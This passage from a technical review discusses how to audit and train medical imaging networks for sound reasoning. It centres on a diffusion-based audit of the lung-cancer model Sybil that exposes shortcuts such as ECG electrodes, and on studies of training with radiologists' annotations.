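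The theorem also does not rule out comparisons with the baseline itself. If the baseline were the same scan with the nodule realistically removed, the scores from integrated gradients would add up to the change in output that the removal caused. But the tester could get the same number by running the network on both scans and subtracting.

That is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the question precisely and then query the network directly. The number of times the network must be run depends on how general the question is. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in brightness can shift the output by more than 1%, and we assume that the output can't change faster than a fixed rate. By their formula, reaching 90% sensitivity takes about five runs for one pixel and roughly 20,000 for ten. Checking every possible change to a nodule would be impractical, but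 checking the effect of removing it takes one extra run.

### How far the faithfulness position meets its own standard

Supporters can test a specific claim about a network without annotations, such as whether hiding a region lowers the predicted risk. They can also show that a method's maps predict such effects better than a random ranking of regions, preferably using several ways of filling in the hidden regions. They can't yet certify that a map is faithful in general, because reasonable tests give different results and no real scan has a known correct map to compare against. A hospital should therefore be as suspicious of a single faithfulness score as it is of a single IoU.

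Many researchers combine the two kinds of test. For microscope images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends both removal tests and a check of overlap with regions that experts define. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested chest X-ray maps by comparing their overlap with the correct boxes and with misplaced ones, by scoring them against radiologists' outlines, and by covering 256 patches one at a time. Only the patch test did not need annotations. Every model that combined images with text failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

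Sybil processes scans with a convolutional network, so a tester can't leave patches out and must replace them with something that looks like real lung tissue. Sobieski and colleagues therefore used a generative model to remove nodules.

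## Telling an unrecognised signal from a shortcut in a lung-cancer model

When Sybil gives a patient a high risk score that barely depends on the nodules, something else in the scan must account for it. It could be smoking damage, an early sign of cancer that nobody has described, or an electrode on the patient's chest. To try to find out, Sobieski and colleagues replaced parts of scans with synthetic tissue and ran Sybil again. They presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2026 and describe it as the first audit of Sybil to use interventions. The audit shows which regions change the score, but whether a network should use those regions is a medical question that also requires evidence about patients.

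### Removing and inserting nodules

Painting over a nodule in grey or black would give Sybil an image unlike anything in its training data, so Sobieski and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by gradually restoring damaged ones. They cut cubes 64 voxels wide (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel) from random places in the NLST scans, blanked out a random blob covering up to 40% of each cube, and trained the model to restore it. Nobody had to mark any nodules. Nodules take up so little of the lungs that the missing part rarely contained one, so the model learned to fill gaps in the lung with healthy tissue.

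Removing a nodule then takes four steps:

1. Blank out the volume that the annotation covers.
2. Have the diffusion model fill the gap in 100 small steps, with the surrounding tissue as a guide.
3. Leave every voxel outside the gap as it was.
4. Run Sybil on the original and the edited scan, and compare the scores.

To insert a nodule, the researchers copied one from another patient and pasted it into the scan. A plain copy has a visible seam, so they partly scrambled the pasted region and had the diffusion model restore it. Too little scrambling leaves the seam, and too much causes the model to replace the nodule with something else. They scrambled the region 30% of the way to complete erasure.

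The model's fillings differed from the original tissue by an average of 66 Hounsfield units (on this CT scale, air is −1,000 and water is 0), compared with 147 for the better of two existing generators that the researchers adapted for the task. However, both of those generators scored higher on structural similarity.

### Checking the edits

Two board-certified radiologists judged whether each of 40 cubes of lung was real healthy tissue, as half were, or had had a nodule removed. They were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They tended to call cubes real, and calling every cube real would have scored 50%. They made only 80 judgements in total, so the result is also compatible with a true accuracy of about two in three.

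For insertions, the radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and transplanted nodules at 11 levels of scrambling. They looked for changes in the nodule's structure or its signs of malignancy, and for a poor fit with the surrounding lung. At the 30% level, the nodules consistently kept their properties and showed no visible flaws.

An edit that fools a radiologist might still disturb a network, since networks can detect patterns in scans that people can't see. As a control, Sobieski and colleagues used synthetic tissue to replace random regions of lung that contained no annotated nodule and that Sybil's attention mechanism had not highlighted. The score hardly changed. If synthetic tissue itself disturbed Sybil, these edits should have changed the score too.

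The results were also repeatable. Five separate fillings of the same gap gave almost the same contribution for a nodule. When the researchers used four simple fillings instead, such as the average brightness of the scan, the contributions varied far more, typically by orders of magnitude.

### Calculating each nodule's contribution

Sobieski and colleagues ran Sybil on every combination of present and removed nodules. A scan with two nodules has four versions: one with both nodules, two with only one, and one with neither. The number of runs doubles with each additional nodule, so a scan with five nodules requires 32 runs, but the diffusion model has to remove each nodule only once.

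The table gives invented results for a scan with nodules A and B. It also shows each risk $p$ as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The researchers used this scale because the network adds up evidence in log-odds before converting the total into a probability.

| Nodules left in the scan | Risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | −1.66 |
| A only | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| B only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| A and B | 0.40 | −0.41 |

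On the log-odds scale, A adds 0.81 to the scan without nodules and B adds 0.27. Together they add 1.25, which is 0.17 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra amount is their interaction. The general formula is

$$f(x) \approx \mu_x + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij} n_i n_j$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if the researchers have removed it, $\phi_i$ is that nodule's own contribution and $\phi_{ij}$ is the interaction between two nodules. The term $\mu_x$ is the background, meaning the log-odds for the same scan with every listed nodule removed. For scans with three or more nodules, the researchers estimate the contributions with a version of Shapley values, the averaging method from game theory.

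In most scans, the nodules' separate contributions were enough for a near-perfect fit, and adding interactions accounted for almost all the rest. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil handles nodules as separate units whose effects add up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because LUNA25 lists 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, so many of its scans must have only one. With one nodule, the formula fits exactly however the network works, and with two it does so once the interaction is included, so only scans with more than two really test it.

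To summarise a scan in one number, the researchers defined the relative nodule contribution (RNC), which is the share of the predicted risk that disappears when all the nodules are removed:

$$\text{RNC} = \frac{\text{risk with nodules} - \text{risk without nodules}}{\text{risk with nodules}}$$

In the invented example, the RNC is (0.40 − 0.16)/0.40, or 0.60. An RNC of 0 means removing the nodules did not change the predicted risk, and a negative value means removing them raised it.

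The RNC also depends on the background risk. If the same two nodules added the same 1.25 log-odds in a patient with a background risk of 0.84, the total would rise to 0.95 and the RNC would be only 0.11. A low RNC in a patient with a very high background risk may therefore mean that the score had little room to rise, not that the network failed to detect the nodules.

### Where Sybil's scores fit medical knowledge

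Malignant nodules often raised Sybil's score substantially, while nodules in most benign LUNA25 cases contributed little. Nodules accounted for more of the risk in the researchers' internal collection, which has more patients with severe disease, than in LUNA25, but more benign nodules also had large effects there. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil often distinguishes malignant from benign nodules as a radiologist would.

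The model's scores separate patients with and without lung cancer better on average than case by case. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, the median one-year score was 3.1% for patients who had lung cancer and 1.1% for those who did not, but the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.666.

Some of the false alarms in the audit were reasonable. In one benign case with five nodules, the nodules accounted for 60% of the predicted risk, almost all of it from a large, dense nodule in the upper right lung. Two smaller nodules in the left lung had almost no effect. A radiologist would probably have worried about the same nodule. Doctors learned it was harmless by watching it for years, but Sybil had only one scan.

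Sybil's response to a nodule's position also fits what doctors know. Sobieski and colleagues took 20 nodules, half of them malignant, and inserted each into the scans of 12 patients at about 900 positions, producing around 200,000 edited scans. The same nodule raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the middle or lower ones, while being in the left or right lung made no difference. The established formulas doctors use to estimate a nodule's risk also treat an upper-lobe position as a warning sign.

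Sybil's score depended on where in the chest the nodule lay as well as on the nodule itself, but a radiologist's outline marks only the nodule. An explanation map could therefore match the outline perfectly and still leave out part of what determined the score.

### Where they do not

Among the confirmed cancers in LUNA25, the RNCs formed two groups. The nodules accounted for much of the risk in the first group and almost none in the second, even though the patients in the second group had malignant nodules whose locations the dataset records.

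In one patient with cancer, Sybil greatly underestimated the risk. The patient's two nodules contributed 11% of the score. Sybil gave more weight to the spiky nodule than to the other, as a radiologist would, but not enough. Both nodules lay next to the pleura, the lining of the lung. In another patient, Sybil missed a malignant nodule at the pleura on successive yearly scans.

The insertions suggest these were not isolated misses. When Sobieski and colleagues moved a malignant nodule towards the edge of the lung, its effect on the score tended to shrink, which did not happen with benign nodules. Distance from the pleura by itself explained only 7% of the variation in the nodules' effects, but 46% once the analysis allowed for differences between nodules. This matters because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually begins in the outer part of the lung.

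Sobieski and colleagues suspect that zero-padding is the cause. When a filter reaches the border of an image, the software fills in zeros for the missing values beyond it, which can weaken the network's responses near the edge. This explanation is plausible but untested, and one reason to doubt it is that the chest wall separates the pleura from the border of the scan. Another possible explanation is that a nodule touching the chest wall stands out less because it has less dark lung around it. Retraining the network with a different kind of padding would help decide between the two explanations.

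The nodule Sybil relied on could also change from one year to the next. In another benign case, nodules accounted for 78% of the predicted risk, and one nodule with a dense centre and a hazy rim contributed most of that. This appearance can mean invasive cancer or pneumonia, so a high score was defensible. On the patient's later scans, however, the score depended mainly on a different nodule and hardly at all on the first.

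To look beyond the nodules, the researchers also replaced the regions where Sybil's attention was strongest. In one scan, the region with the largest effect contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient and the scanner table. Another region, which contained part of the patient's jaw, lowered the score. In other scans, the score depended on a metal object behind the patient's back or on a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland).

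This search also found the two ECG electrodes that accounted for half of the risk in a benign case. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil had learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. If so, the electrodes are a shortcut like the chest drain in pneumothorax, since they are in the image only because medical staff decided to attach them.

A goitre, unlike an artefact, is part of the patient's body, and radiologists recognise it. Sobieski and colleagues still class it with the artefacts, on the grounds that nothing in medicine justifies using it to predict lung cancer. That is a reasonable default, but researchers could test it by checking whether people with a goitre develop lung cancer more often than others of the same age and smoking history.

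These examples show that Sybil can respond to such objects, but not how often it does. The search may also have missed some of these objects because it started from the attention branch. Sybil's other branch, which passes on the strongest responses from anywhere in the scan, could respond to an object that the attention branch gives little weight.

### Two readings of a score that owes nothing to the nodules

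The hardest case to interpret is the patient with cancer whose nodules had no net effect on Sybil's correctly high score. Each nodule by itself lowered the predicted risk, but their interaction cancelled this out. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil was right for the wrong reasons, because it ignored clear signs of malignancy and relied on the rest of the scan.

The rest of the scan may instead have justified the score. Someone whose lungs show heavy smoking damage is at high risk with or without a nodule, and a model that predicts cancer six years ahead should take that damage into account. Sobieski and colleagues accept this reasoning for benign cases. They write that it makes sense for the nodule to contribute little in these cases, because the risk should rest on background signs such as emphysema.

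But Sybil produces its score before anyone knows which nodules are malignant. If a background sign is good evidence in a patient whose nodule turns out to be benign, it is equally good evidence in a patient whose biopsy later finds cancer, so the biopsy result can't make it a wrong reason for the score.

Sobieski and colleagues make a stronger case when they point to the nodules, which they describe as having distinct malignant patterns. A radiologist who saw those patterns would raise the estimate above the background risk, and Sybil did not. That is a fault even if the background was a good reason for concern. Both readings can therefore be true of the same score, which may rest on sound evidence but leave out the most important evidence in the scan.

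The harm this does depends on how a hospital uses the score. If a high score only leads to an earlier scan, this patient benefits, and the radiologist who reads it will probably notice the nodules. If doctors use the score to decide whether a nodule needs a biopsy, it will mislead them, because it would have been the same without the nodule.

One correct score is also weak evidence that the background is informative. The audit's threshold for high risk was low enough to catch at least 95% of cancers. A threshold that low usually flags many people who don't have cancer, so some patients with cancer will score above it by chance.

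In a preliminary analysis, Sobieski and colleagues found that the background risk rose with the patient's age in both datasets (p = 0.05 and p = 0.027). They suggest that Sybil infers age from general features of the scan, such as bone density. If so, the background would reflect a real risk factor, but part of the score would repeat what is already in the patient's record. The evidence is thin because older patients also tend to have more emphysema and more years of smoking, and the analysis doesn't show which of the three Sybil responded to.

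### What the background may still contain

The audit calculates the background by subtraction, so the background includes everything the researchers did not remove, and some of that may be signs of the cancer itself. A tumour can pull in the tissue around it, thicken the nearby pleura or spread to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, and these changes remain after the researchers replace the nodule. Sybil might detect the cancer from these changes, and the audit would count this as background.

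The LUNA25 results are especially open to this objection because its nodules are marked with approximate spheres, and a sphere that is too small leaves part of the nodule in the scan. The diffusion model fills the gap to match the surroundings, so it could extend leftover tumour into it. The radiologists' outlines reduce this problem in the internal collection. The diffusion model also had trouble replacing unusually large nodules, and any nodule that nobody had listed would count as background.

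The control experiment with random regions doesn't rule out a signal spread through both lungs. If a patient has emphysema throughout both lungs, the diffusion model will probably fill any gap with more emphysema to match the surrounding tissue. The score would then stay the same even if it depended heavily on emphysema.

Memorisation could also explain the cancers in LUNA25 whose nodules contributed nothing. LUNA25 is a subset of the NLST, and Sybil's developers trained it on NLST scans, so some of the audited scans may have been in the training data. If Sybil memorised those scans, it could give the right answer for a patient based on any distinctive feature of the scan. Nodules mattered more in the internal collection, which is separate from the NLST, but its patients also had more severe disease, which could explain the difference equally well. Repeating the analysis only on NLST scans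 that Sybil's developers held out of training would settle whether memorisation is responsible.

### Tests that could separate the two readings

Removing a suspected feature from one scan shows whether Sybil's score depends on it, but not whether that dependence makes Sybil better or worse at predicting cancer. To test that, researchers could remove the feature, such as electrodes, from every scan in a large test set and recalculate the AUC. If Sybil ranked patients just as well without the electrodes, they contributed nothing useful. If the AUC fell, they carried some information, though perhaps only because staff attach them to patients who are already ill. Sobieski and colleagues have removed features for individual Sybil predictions, but they report changes in predicted risk, not accuracy.

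To test the effect of emphysema, a generator would have to make the whole lung look undamaged, rather than fill one gap, while keeping the nodules, bones and scanner characteristics the same. If Sybil's background risk then dropped sharply, smoking damage would account for a large part of that risk.

External validation can distinguish a signal from a shortcut only if the shortcut is absent from the new hospital's scans. Sybil has performed well in several hospitals and countries, but it could still be relying on electrodes if those hospitals also scanned patients wearing them. To rule this out, researchers would have to record which scans contain electrodes or gown snaps and calculate the AUC for the scans without any.

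Researchers can make a similar comparison with smoking damage, because people who have never smoked mostly lack it. In Lee and colleagues' study, Sybil performed close to chance at predicting future cancers in never-smokers and light smokers. That could mean Sybil relies on smoking damage, but these cancers may instead have different early signs.

A Korean study by Kim's team appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' findings. Healthcare in Europe reports good performance at both one and six years, including in people who had never smoked. According to Diagnostic Imaging, 115 of the 257 participants who developed cancer within six years were never-smokers, far more than the 41 cancers among never-smokers and light smokers in Lee and colleagues' study. The two results can both be right because the Korean six-year figure includes cancers that were already visible on the first scan. Separating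 visible from future cancers in the Korean data would be a much better test than either study has provided.

Scanner settings are easier to test, because researchers can change them without changing the patient. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) used the raw measurements from 169 scans to study how Sybil responds to a range of settings. Two images built from the same measurements show the same lungs, so any difference between their scores must come from the processing. *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* similarly ran Sybil on matched pairs of NLST image series. Sybil's score is known to change with slice thickness and sharpness, so at least part of it can come from the equipment.

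### Comparing patients who are otherwise alike

If Sybil's background risk only reflects age, smoking and emphysema, it should not predict cancer among people who are alike in all three. A test could compare 1,000 people with high scores and 1,000 with low scores, all aged 60 to 65 with similar smoking histories, similar emphysema and no visible nodule. If 20 of the high scorers and 8 of the low scorers develop lung cancer within six years, the score contains information beyond those known risk factors. If 14 in each group do, the known factors explain why the score seemed to predict cancer. In practice, researchers usually adjust for these factors with a statistical model instead of finding closely matched patients.

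*Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* did this for another network, CXR Lung-Risk, which predicts death from lung disease from a single chest X-ray. The developers trained it on 147,497 X-rays from 40,643 people and tested it on 15,976 others in three groups. After adjustment for age, smoking, findings on the X-ray and other risk factors, people with higher scores still died of lung disease more often. The largest hazard ratio was 11.86, meaning a death rate nearly 12 times that of the comparison group. Adding the score to a statistical model that included other risk factors also improved the model's predictions in all three groups.

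Sybil would need that kind of result before anyone could say it had detected an unrecognised signal, but the result would not be conclusive. Adjustment removes only the effects of recorded factors, so a score could still pass because it reflected the hospital's equipment or an illness missing from the records. Researchers would therefore need to combine the result with the tests for artefacts.

Researchers have tested Sybil with simpler comparisons within groups. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* calculated Sybil's AUC separately for men and women among 6,127 people in a screening programme. Recognising a patient's sex can't help Sybil rank people of the same sex, yet its six-year AUC was 0.87 for women and 0.79 for men. Sybil therefore uses more than sex, though much of its success may come from visible nodules. Lee and colleagues divided people by smoking history, which roughly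 adjusts for smoking, but people within each group could still differ widely in age and emphysema.

### Following patients flagged without a visible lesion

Researchers can test directly whether the background of a scan predicts cancer by following people who have a high score but no visible lesion, because a nodule can't explain their score. Lee and colleagues did this retrospectively, using scans from 2004 to 2021 and existing diagnoses. *Deep learning-based lung cancer risk assessment using chest computed tomography images* describes other models, developed for people without nodules of 8 mm or more, and reports accurate predictions of cancer within five years. This gives some support to the idea that scans contain background risk, but smaller nodules could have contributed to the predictions.

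A study that followed people from the time of the prediction would have to be large. In Lee and colleagues' sample, 24 of 2,848 heavy smokers developed lung cancer within six years. At that rate, about eight in 1,000 heavy smokers would develop lung cancer over the same period, and some of those cancers would have been visible at the start. A trial designed only to show whether the score improves screening might be too small or too short to answer this question.

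The study would also have to scan high and low scorers on the same schedule. If doctors knew the scores and scanned high scorers more often, they would find more cancers in that group, including slow-growing ones that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The score would then seem to predict cancer partly because high scorers had been scanned more often.

Once some of these people had developed cancer, researchers could return to their first scans and use the diffusion model to replace the apparently normal tissue where each tumour later grew. If the score fell, Sybil had probably responded to an early local sign of the tumour, and radiologists would know exactly where to look for that sign. If the score didn't change, it must have depended on something elsewhere in the scan.

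## Whether training a model on radiologists' annotations makes it better

If matching maps are a sign of sound reasoning, training a network to produce them should make it more accurate on new patients. Developers can test this with attribution supervision, which penalizes maps or attention outside the annotation during training. In experiments since 2017, this has often moved the maps towards the lesion, sometimes greatly, but has not reliably improved accuracy.

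### How the penalty works

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added to the usual loss function a term that grows when the output is sensitive to pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

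The first term is the usual error, which is small when the network gives the correct class $k$ a high probability $\hat y_{nk}$. In the second term, $x_{nd}$ is the brightness of pixel $d$ in image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert considers that pixel irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term, a standard precaution, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

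Suppose a network gives a scan with cancer a probability of 0.80, so the usual error is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. The gradient in the second term is 0.05 at a nodule pixel and 0.03 at an electrode pixel. With $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, the value in most of Ross and colleagues' experiments, the electrode pixel adds 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.90, and the nodule pixel adds nothing. Ignoring the last term, the loss is 1.12. If training cut the electrode's gradient to 0.01, the loss would drop to 0.46 even if the probability of cancer fell to 0.70, so training can favor a network that is less sensitive to the electrode but also less confident in the right answer.

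Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients outside the annotation instead of enlarging those inside it. Even relevant pixels often have small gradients when a prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. They report that the penalty solved this problem. In a simpler experiment, where either of two patterns identified the class, 50 annotated images were enough to switch the network from one pattern to the other, as long as every training batch included some of them.

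A network could still avoid the penalty and keep using the shortcut if its output depended on whether an electrode was present but not on slight changes in the electrode's brightness.

### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons if its rules generalise well and conform to experts' knowledge. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether those two properties go together in medical images, expecting that they would.

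The researchers planted a shortcut in each of two datasets. For enlarged hearts, they combined X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, a collection from another centre. In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and in the test set they reversed the proportions. For pneumonia, they did the same with the view (whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back). A network that learned to recognise the hospital or the view would do well in training and badly in the test.

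The researchers compared an ordinary network with five that used information about the relevant region:

- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) used Ross and colleagues' penalty.
- GradMask also penalised gradients outside the region, but used the gradient of the difference between the scores for the two classes.
- ActDiff ran each image through the network twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalised any difference between the network's internal responses.
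- The adversarial method trained a second network to tell from those internal responses whether the image was intact, and trained the classifier to prevent it from succeeding.
- The masked network, a control, trained only on images with the outside shuffled.

ActDiff's loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual error and $o$ is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for an image. If the two lists are identical, nothing outside the region has affected that layer.

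The relevant region for pneumonia was the boxes that marked the disease, but for enlarged hearts it was only a large circle that excluded the edges of the image. A high IoU for enlarged hearts therefore meant little more than avoiding the shoulders and corners.

The table shows averages over ten training runs. An AUC of 0.20 means the network usually ranked patients without pneumonia above those with it. This happened because the planted link was reversed in the test. The IoU was calculated from integrated gradients maps, each cut down to as many pixels as the region contained.

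| Method | Pneumonia, view reversed: AUC | IoU | Enlarged heart, hospital reversed: AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

ActDiff raised the pneumonia network's AUC to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 that an ordinary network reached on data without the planted link. But the network's maps overlapped the boxes less than they did without ActDiff, even when the researchers made the maps with plain gradients or occlusion. GradMask's maps overlapped the boxes more than the ordinary network's did, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

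The results for enlarged hearts support matching more, since ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. But the gains in AUC were only 0.03 and 0.04, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 between the ordinary network's training runs. When Viviano and colleagues removed the planted link, GradMask still raised the IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, but it raised the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

### Why overlap and accuracy came apart

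Overlap and accuracy did rise together in an artificial task where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in one corner, probably because the box was separate from the crosses. A penalty on pixels outside the annotation can't remove a shortcut that is also inside it, as can happen in X-rays. The view of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs inside the radiologist's annotation, and Zech and colleagues found that the hospital can be identified from most parts of an X-ray.

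Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a network can build a filter from tissue inside the region and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere in the image. Sybil's developers similarly trained its attention on annotations, but some of its scores still depended on objects outside the patient's body.

It is also possible that ActDiff's network used the right part of the lung, but integrated gradients, plain gradients and occlusion all failed to show it. Even then, a hospital that judged the network by these maps would have rejected the best of the six for pneumonia.

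Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small (2,696 training images for pneumonia and 5,542 for enlarged hearts) and that the training and test images differed greatly. They also chose each method's settings on a validation set with the same reversed link as the test set, which let them tune for that change in advance, an advantage a hospital would lack. The results are good evidence that accuracy can improve without better overlap, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in ordinary clinical data, where differences between hospitals are usually less extreme.

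### The cost of ignoring the rest of the image

Attribution supervision can also discard useful information. Without the planted link, ActDiff lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60, and the masked network dropped to 0.50. Training difficulties may explain some of this loss, but one would also expect it if the rest of the X-ray contained real evidence of illness. GradMask and RRR, which penalise gradients less drastically, barely lowered the AUC (0.75 each).

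The risk is greater for a model that predicts future lung cancer. If a radiologist outlines one nodule and the developer treats everything else as irrelevant, the loss penalises the network for using emphysema or a suspicious nodule in the other lung. For a scan with no lesion, a developer using Ross and colleagues' loss can set $A$ to 0 throughout, but then the penalty has no effect and the network can still use a shortcut to recognise healthy patients. Setting $A$ to 1 throughout penalises sensitivity to every pixel, which could suppress the background signs that a risk model needs.

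Ross and colleagues offer another approach for cases where nobody knows the right reasons. They train one network without annotations, find the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second network with a penalty on those pixels. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, then let an expert compare the networks. In their experiment with two patterns, the first network used one, the second used the other, and the third did no better than guessing. On chest scans, the first network might rely on nodules and the second on smoking damage, giving doctors two candidate signals to assess. But like attribution supervision, the method would work poorly on a shortcut that shared its pixels with the disease.

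### Four studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have used better networks and more carefully designed penalties. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied two penalties to a vision transformer that identified four chest conditions. The first penalised attention that didn't match the annotations. The second, which needed no annotations, penalised similar attention maps for different diseases.

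In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded attention inside the outlined object as well as penalising attention outside it. They tested six networks on photographs of pets and flowers and on one medical dataset of breast ultrasound images.

The other two studies used chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a collection in which radiologists drew boxes around findings. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 networks to compare different versions and strengths of a Grad-CAM penalty on seven findings. Their follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), handled 14 findings at once and compared each finding's map only with the boxes for that finding. Otherwise, a misplaced lung-nodule map could go unpenalized if it fell on the box for an enlarged heart.

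| Study | Accuracy | Overlap with annotations | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | AUC rose from 0.881 to 0.893 | Example images only | Not measured |
| Hundal and colleagues, breast ultrasound | Rose by 0.6 to 12.0 percentage points across six networks | IoU of 0.34 to 0.43, against 0.02 to 0.03 with automatically chosen regions | Across all three datasets, deletion area 39% lower and insertion area 35.3% higher than with automatically chosen regions |
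| Faruqui and Dubey, seven findings | Peak accuracy about 1% lower in the example for pleural effusion | Share of the map inside the boxes rose as the penalty grew | Not measured |
| Faruqui and Dubey, 14 findings | F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.037 | Share of the map inside the boxes rose from 0.05–0.14 to 0.40–0.63 | Not measured |

F1 combines the share of the network's positive findings that were correct with the share of real findings that it detected. None of the four studies tested the networks on patients from other hospitals, where a network that had stopped using shortcuts should show the clearest benefit.

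The gain in the study by Shu and colleagues probably didn't come from the annotations. With only the annotation penalty, the AUC was 0.884, little better than the ordinary network's 0.881. With only the penalty that needs no annotations, it was 0.893, the same as with both. Adding the annotations raised F1 from 67.6% to 69.4%, but the scores varied by one or two points between runs.

Hundal and colleagues report the largest improvements, mostly in networks that had done badly without lesion outlines. The two weakest gained about 12 points each, while the best rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also trained networks with regions chosen by CLIP, a general-purpose model that links images and text. The resulting maps almost entirely missed the lesions in the ultrasound images, yet these networks averaged 83.6%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary networks and about 85.5% for those trained on the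 real outlines. So most of the improvement didn't require maps that matched the lesions. A penalty on attention, whichever regions it favours, may help partly by discouraging the network from memorising a small dataset.

The faithfulness result is also less clear than it looks, because Hundal and colleagues compared deletion and insertion scores across networks trained in different ways and replaced the removed pixels with zeros. Still, theirs was the only one of the four studies to test whether the highlighted regions affected the output.

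In the study of 14 findings, a tenth of the maximum penalty produced most of the improvement in overlap. For one network, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.553 at that setting and to 0.625 at the maximum. F1 changed little, which might mean that the network had switched to better evidence that was about equally predictive, or that training had altered the Grad-CAM maps more than the reasons for the predictions. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to test them, and they state that better alignment doesn't establish causal faithfulness. They also trained each network only once at each setting, so small changes in F1 could be due to chance.

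A stronger penalty can make a map less useful for finding disease. In the study of seven findings, a larger share of the map fell inside the boxes as the penalty grew, but the map reached fewer of the boxes. For a patient with fluid on both sides of the chest, such a map might draw less of the doctor's attention to healthy tissue but leave the fluid on one side unmarked.

### Training on where radiologists pointed

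Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected richer annotations in *CheXthought*. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to explain their reasoning aloud as they read chest X-rays, while using a cursor to trace the regions they were considering. The collection covers 50,312 images. Pairs of readers agreed fairly well on where to point, with an average IoU of 0.60.

The team trained one version of a vision-language model on the spoken reasoning and another on the reasoning together with the cursor positions. They compared the models' Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' traces on 300 new images. Adding the cursor positions lowered the average correlation from 0.083, a very weak match, to −0.004, which is no match. The match improved for some findings, including consolidation, but worsened for others, including pneumonia and enlarged hearts.

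Accuracy still improved, from 52.3% to 62.7% on 600 X-rays from two outside collections. Nearly all of the gain came from one collection, MIMIC, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 59.0%, compared with 64.3% to 66.3% on the NIH images. The four penalty studies lack an external test like this. Information from radiologists made the model better on new patients without making its maps look more like theirs, the same pattern that Viviano and colleagues found with ActDiff.

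Sharma and colleagues also covered the relevant part of each X-ray with black pixels and checked whether the model still reported the disease. The version trained on cursor positions still reported it in 4% of cases, the version trained on reasoning alone in 6%, and the model before either kind of training in 19.6%. The difference between the two trained versions could easily be due to chance. Both therefore seem to have relied on the right region, although their maps hardly resembled the radiologists' traces. Grad-CAM may be a poor guide to what this kind of model relies on, as it was for Chapagai and colleagues' vision transformer. A fairer test would also cover an irrelevant region, since a model might report fewer findings whenever part of the image is black.

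### A model built to compare the edges of masses

The strongest case for training on annotations comes from a model that uses them to learn what to recognise as well as where. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, designed a network for breast masses on mammograms. Radiologists judge such masses partly by their margins. A sharp, well-defined edge is reassuring, while a spiculated edge, with thin spikes reaching into the surrounding tissue, suggests cancer. The model works in five steps:

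1. It takes a crop of the mammogram around the mass and converts it into a 14 by 14 grid of features.
2. It compares each cell with a set of prototypes, which are small patches from training images with a known type of margin.
3. It converts the distance $d$ between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.4 and a distance of 4 gives 0.22.
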